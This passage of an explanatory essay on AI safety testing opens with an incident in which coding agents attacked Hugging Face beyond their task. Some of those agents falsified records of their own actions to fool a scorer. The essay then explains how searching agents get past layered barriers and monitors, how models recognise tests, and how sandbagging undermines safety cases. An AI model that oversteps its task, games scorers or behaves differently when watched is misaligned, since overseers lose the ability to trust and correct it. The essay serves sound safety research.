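METR's evidence that the behaviour was directed at a goal is strong. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went ahead anyway. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of the work assignments on the board during its active periods. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents. At least a fifth of those studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent did so, in small tests aimed at the automated scorer rather than the people at OpenAI.

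An earlier account in Fortune (2026) sounds milder. It quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. That is compatible with METR's findings, since an agent can pursue a high score without aiming to do damage. Some agents also refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. METR's account is weakened by the fact that METR had only six days to read more than a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

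Safeguards that rarely all fail by chance can be much weaker against an agent that is searching for a way past them. Suppose a system has three barriers, and each attempt at a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past it. If an accident requires all three to fail by chance on the same occasion, it will happen on average once in a billion occasions. An agent that keeps its progress after passing each barrier needs on average 1,000 attempts per barrier, or 3,000 in all. If 1,200 agents share what they find, they need only two or three attempts each on average.

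When an agent searches for a way through several barriers, the effort needed to pass each one adds up instead of multiplying. OpenAI's technical report recommends overlapping, independent controls because agents would have to get past all of them simultaneously. That is true only if something undoes the agents' progress between attempts, such as regularly rebuilding the sandbox and everything it shares with other sandboxes.

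An agent searching for a way past the barriers risks detection with each attempt. A monitor that notices one attempt in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one in 3,000. Monitoring therefore has an advantage over adding another barrier, as long as the agents can't tamper with the monitor and someone responds to its alerts. At OpenAI, monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests were running again by 7 July.

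## What testing can show about rare AI failures

The agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved often enough for OpenAI's monitoring tools to raise alerts. Developers have more trouble with behaviour so rare that it never appears in a test.

Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10 million queries. A test of 100,000 queries has a 1 per cent chance of showing it, but a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce it about 100 times a day. Testers would need about 30 million queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries. Even if a test of 100,000 queries finds no failures, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures a day at a billion queries.

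### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used more of the available information. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so researchers can multiply these to find how likely it was to give a particular harmful answer, even if it refused. They call this the query's elicitation probability, *p*. Their method has four steps:

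1. Collect queries like those the model will receive, and find *p* for each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries than the test contained.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. In practice, it means that if *p* is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so the next ones should be about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2:

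| Number of queries | Highest chance for any one query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 50 on average. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

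The overall risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. The forecasts also depend on only ten data points. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had measured. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale. The researchers expect the method to work at that range too, but checking would be too expensive.

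### Making a rare failure common

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, the model complied at least once with 74 per cent of the requests.

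Collecting that many answers is expensive, so they used importance sampling, in which researchers build a version of the model that fails often, sample from it and correct for the difference. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 500 tries, the unsafe version produces it about 50 times. Each of these counts as only a thousandth of a failure, because the real model was 1,000 times less likely to give that answer. The estimate is:

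50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

Sampling the real model 500 times would have had only a 5 per cent chance of showing the failure even once. The researchers can make the correction without knowing the answer in advance, because both versions give the probability of every token.

Two other papers build the unsafe version differently: *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026).

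| | How they make failures common | Rarest events | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Alter the model's internal activity while it writes | About 1 in 10,000 | Similar to direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Reverse the effect of safety training and exaggerate the reversal | About 1 in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
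| Yang and colleagues | Retrain a copy of the model to fail | 1 in a billion | Usually within a factor of about 16, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million |

Reichherzer and colleagues tested whether retraining a model had made it better at writing secure code for comparing two secret passwords. A careless comparison takes slightly longer when more characters match, which can leak the secret. A test of 2,000 attempts usually found no mistakes from either the original model or the retrained one, so it could not show whether the training had helped. Direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand attempts to answer that question. With 4,096 attempts, the researchers estimated the failure rate to within a factor of about 2.5 by measuring it where it was high and extrapolating along a straight line to where it was low.

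The line is an empirical pattern that breaks down when failures become very common, so researchers have to choose carefully where to measure. Importance sampling will probably give too low an estimate if the unsafe version never fails in some way that the real model occasionally does. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only the real model, so they don't need to build an unsafe version. They shift effort towards half-finished answers whose internal signals suggest that a failure is coming.

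### Estimating from a model's internals

Sampling methods still need to produce some examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs without such examples. One of their methods records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a word, on 65,536 random inputs. It splits each record into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial records. The estimate is the share of these that would lead the model to choose the word of interest.

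The method assumes that the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton tested it on very small models, for single words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and importance sampling did worse than it had originally. For the rarest words, it often found no input that triggered them and estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. The method based on internal records avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest words. Parulekar and Liu's new method was less biased but less consistent from word to word. Which method did best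 depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates, and for a safety test an estimate of zero is probably the worst error.

All these methods also require someone to define the failure beforehand. A tester who had never imagined agents leaving notes for one another in a software service could not have estimated how often they would do it.

### When real use differs from the tests

Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without changing its meaning. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28 per cent chance with the worst rewording. The first estimate is too low for them to have checked by direct sampling, but the second is easy to confirm.

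Even a very large test can miss a rare failure if it leaves out the kind of query that causes it. Suppose one real query in 1,000 is of a kind that the test doesn't include, and the model fails on 1 per cent of those. These failures would occur about once in 100,000 queries overall, or 10,000 times a day at a billion queries a day. Adding more queries of the kinds already in the test would not reveal them.

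Each new version of a model also starts a new safety record. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of its alignment measures, which cover how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, but slightly worse on a few, including susceptibility to harmful instructions from the business deploying it. A clean record for Sonnet 4.6 on that point would have been mildly misleading about Sonnet 5. Developers can rerun their tests on each new version, but it starts without the months of real use that the older one had.

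### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a reactor, an AI model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and among each company's models, the newest did best.

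These figures measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted or whether it then acts differently. The scores also depend partly on the material. Transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model, and Li and colleagues had to correct for this.

Other evidence suggests that models consider whether they are being tested without being prompted to. Anthropic described rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", meaning that the model doesn't always mention this awareness in its written reasoning. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about the earlier Mythos Preview, the model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which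 safety-related behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or suppressed such internal signals.

Opinions differ on how much models' ability to recognise tests distorts the results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's safety report, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that it wasn't yet affecting them much. He predicted that later models would recognise tests better but mention it less. The second part hasn't held so far, since Anthropic reported more open mentions of testing in Sonnet 5.

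If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it believes that nothing it does will have consequences. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the test machines had live internet access. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the incidents depended on a mistake in the setup. Before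 the review, the number of known incidents was presumably zero.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise by using real conversations. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation*, a blog post by ngloverr, reports that the company replays 1.3 million past conversations, with identifying details removed, through a new model before release, and finds that models almost never realise they are being tested. This also brings the test much closer to real use. But 1.3 million replays without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 430,000, or roughly 2,300 failures in a billion daily queries. The replayed conversations also come from people using an older model, and people may ask a more capable one to do different things.

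### Failures that need more than one model

Most of these tests examine one model at a time. Some failures occur only when two agents interact, for example when one leaves a message and the other acts on it. A tester could run a single agent a million times without seeing such a failure.

The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board could form 719,400 pairs. If only one pair in 100,000 would do something harmful together, a test of ten pairs would almost certainly find no harmful pairs, but the full group would contain about seven. This calculation exaggerates the danger in ordinary use, because most pairs of agents never communicate. It still shows why cutting the links between agents, as OpenAI had meant to do, is more useful than testing many agents separately.

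### What developers conclude from clean tests

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it was allowed to attack. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards customers get, went beyond its target in 48 per cent of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

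That is a large improvement, but a result of 0 per cent means little without the number of cases. If there were 300, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, by the rule of three. The test also looks for a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about. The company has since been more careful. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's risks, OpenAI added a note that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the clean results together with the model's remaining failures, its awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

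Reichherzer and colleagues criticize the field in general for treating zero observed failures as a failure rate, writing that "zero is not a rate". They cite a study of whether a model would deliberately mark work wrongly, which found no cases in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930, at 95% confidence. Developers could easily publish this upper limit beside the zero.

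*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk from the model's alignment is "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The commentary objects to treating the lack of a disaster so far as a sign that the risk is falling, when each model can do more than the last. The objection is fair, because the record so far mostly comes from weaker models.

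Another critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, points out that the AI models that judged Opus 4.8's behaviour came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes only that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, and offers no evidence that the model is unsafe.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), industries with dangerous equipment have used safety cases for decades, but the versions AI developers are adopting depart from many of the established methods and are less effective as a result. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe tests as the main evidence for safety cases across the AI industry.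 They warn that this evidence is no longer valid if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Suppose a developer wants to argue that a model won't break into other people's systems. Three claims could support this:

| Claim | Evidence from a clean test | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | It fails difficult hacking tasks | Testers didn't bring out its full ability, or it underperformed on purpose |
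| The model doesn't try | No attempts in tests of its behaviour | Attempts are too rare for the test, or it recognised the test |
| Safeguards would stop it | They caught every staged attempt | Real attempts differ from the staged ones |

Developers can no longer claim that the most capable models lack the ability to cause serious harm. According to Sify, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore relies on stronger isolation, monitoring of everything the model does during a task, and tests of its behaviour. In one simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is progress, but it falls far short of showing that Astra would almost never attempt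 serious harm.

Combining the second and third claims helps, but less than multiplying the two rates suggests, because the few real attempts may be the hardest for safeguards to detect.

### Whether AI is easier to test than a reactor

Engineers can't melt down a reactor 100,000 times to study how it fails, but AI developers can copy a model and test it repeatedly from the same starting state. They can also attack it, build a deliberately unsafe version to study, and repeat all the tests for every new release. At a tenth of a cent per query, the 30 million queries that would probably reveal a one in 10 million behaviour would cost $30,000, a small expense for a large AI company.

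The advantage continues after release. A reactor operator might wait centuries to observe a rare failure, but at a billion queries a day, an AI behaviour that occurs once in 10 million queries would appear about every 14 minutes. If a developer first released the model to 1 per cent of its users, the behaviour would appear about once a day, and the developer could fix it before releasing the model to everyone else.

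This reply is strong for short questions and answers whose failures are easy to notice and do limited harm, but weaker for agents. If each trial were a long task costing $10, the same 30 million trials would cost $300 million, and most would have to be realistic enough that the agent didn't recognise them as tests.

Adversarial testing doesn't fill the gap either, because finding a prompt that makes a model fail doesn't show how often the model would fail in use, as Yang and colleagues point out. Jones and colleagues add that such searches can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

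Some failures would be unacceptable even once. A model that answers a billion queries a day would need a failure rate below about one in 500 billion to have a better than even chance of getting through a year without one. The rarest events Yang and colleagues could check had a probability of one in a billion, and they worked with models far smaller than those the public uses.
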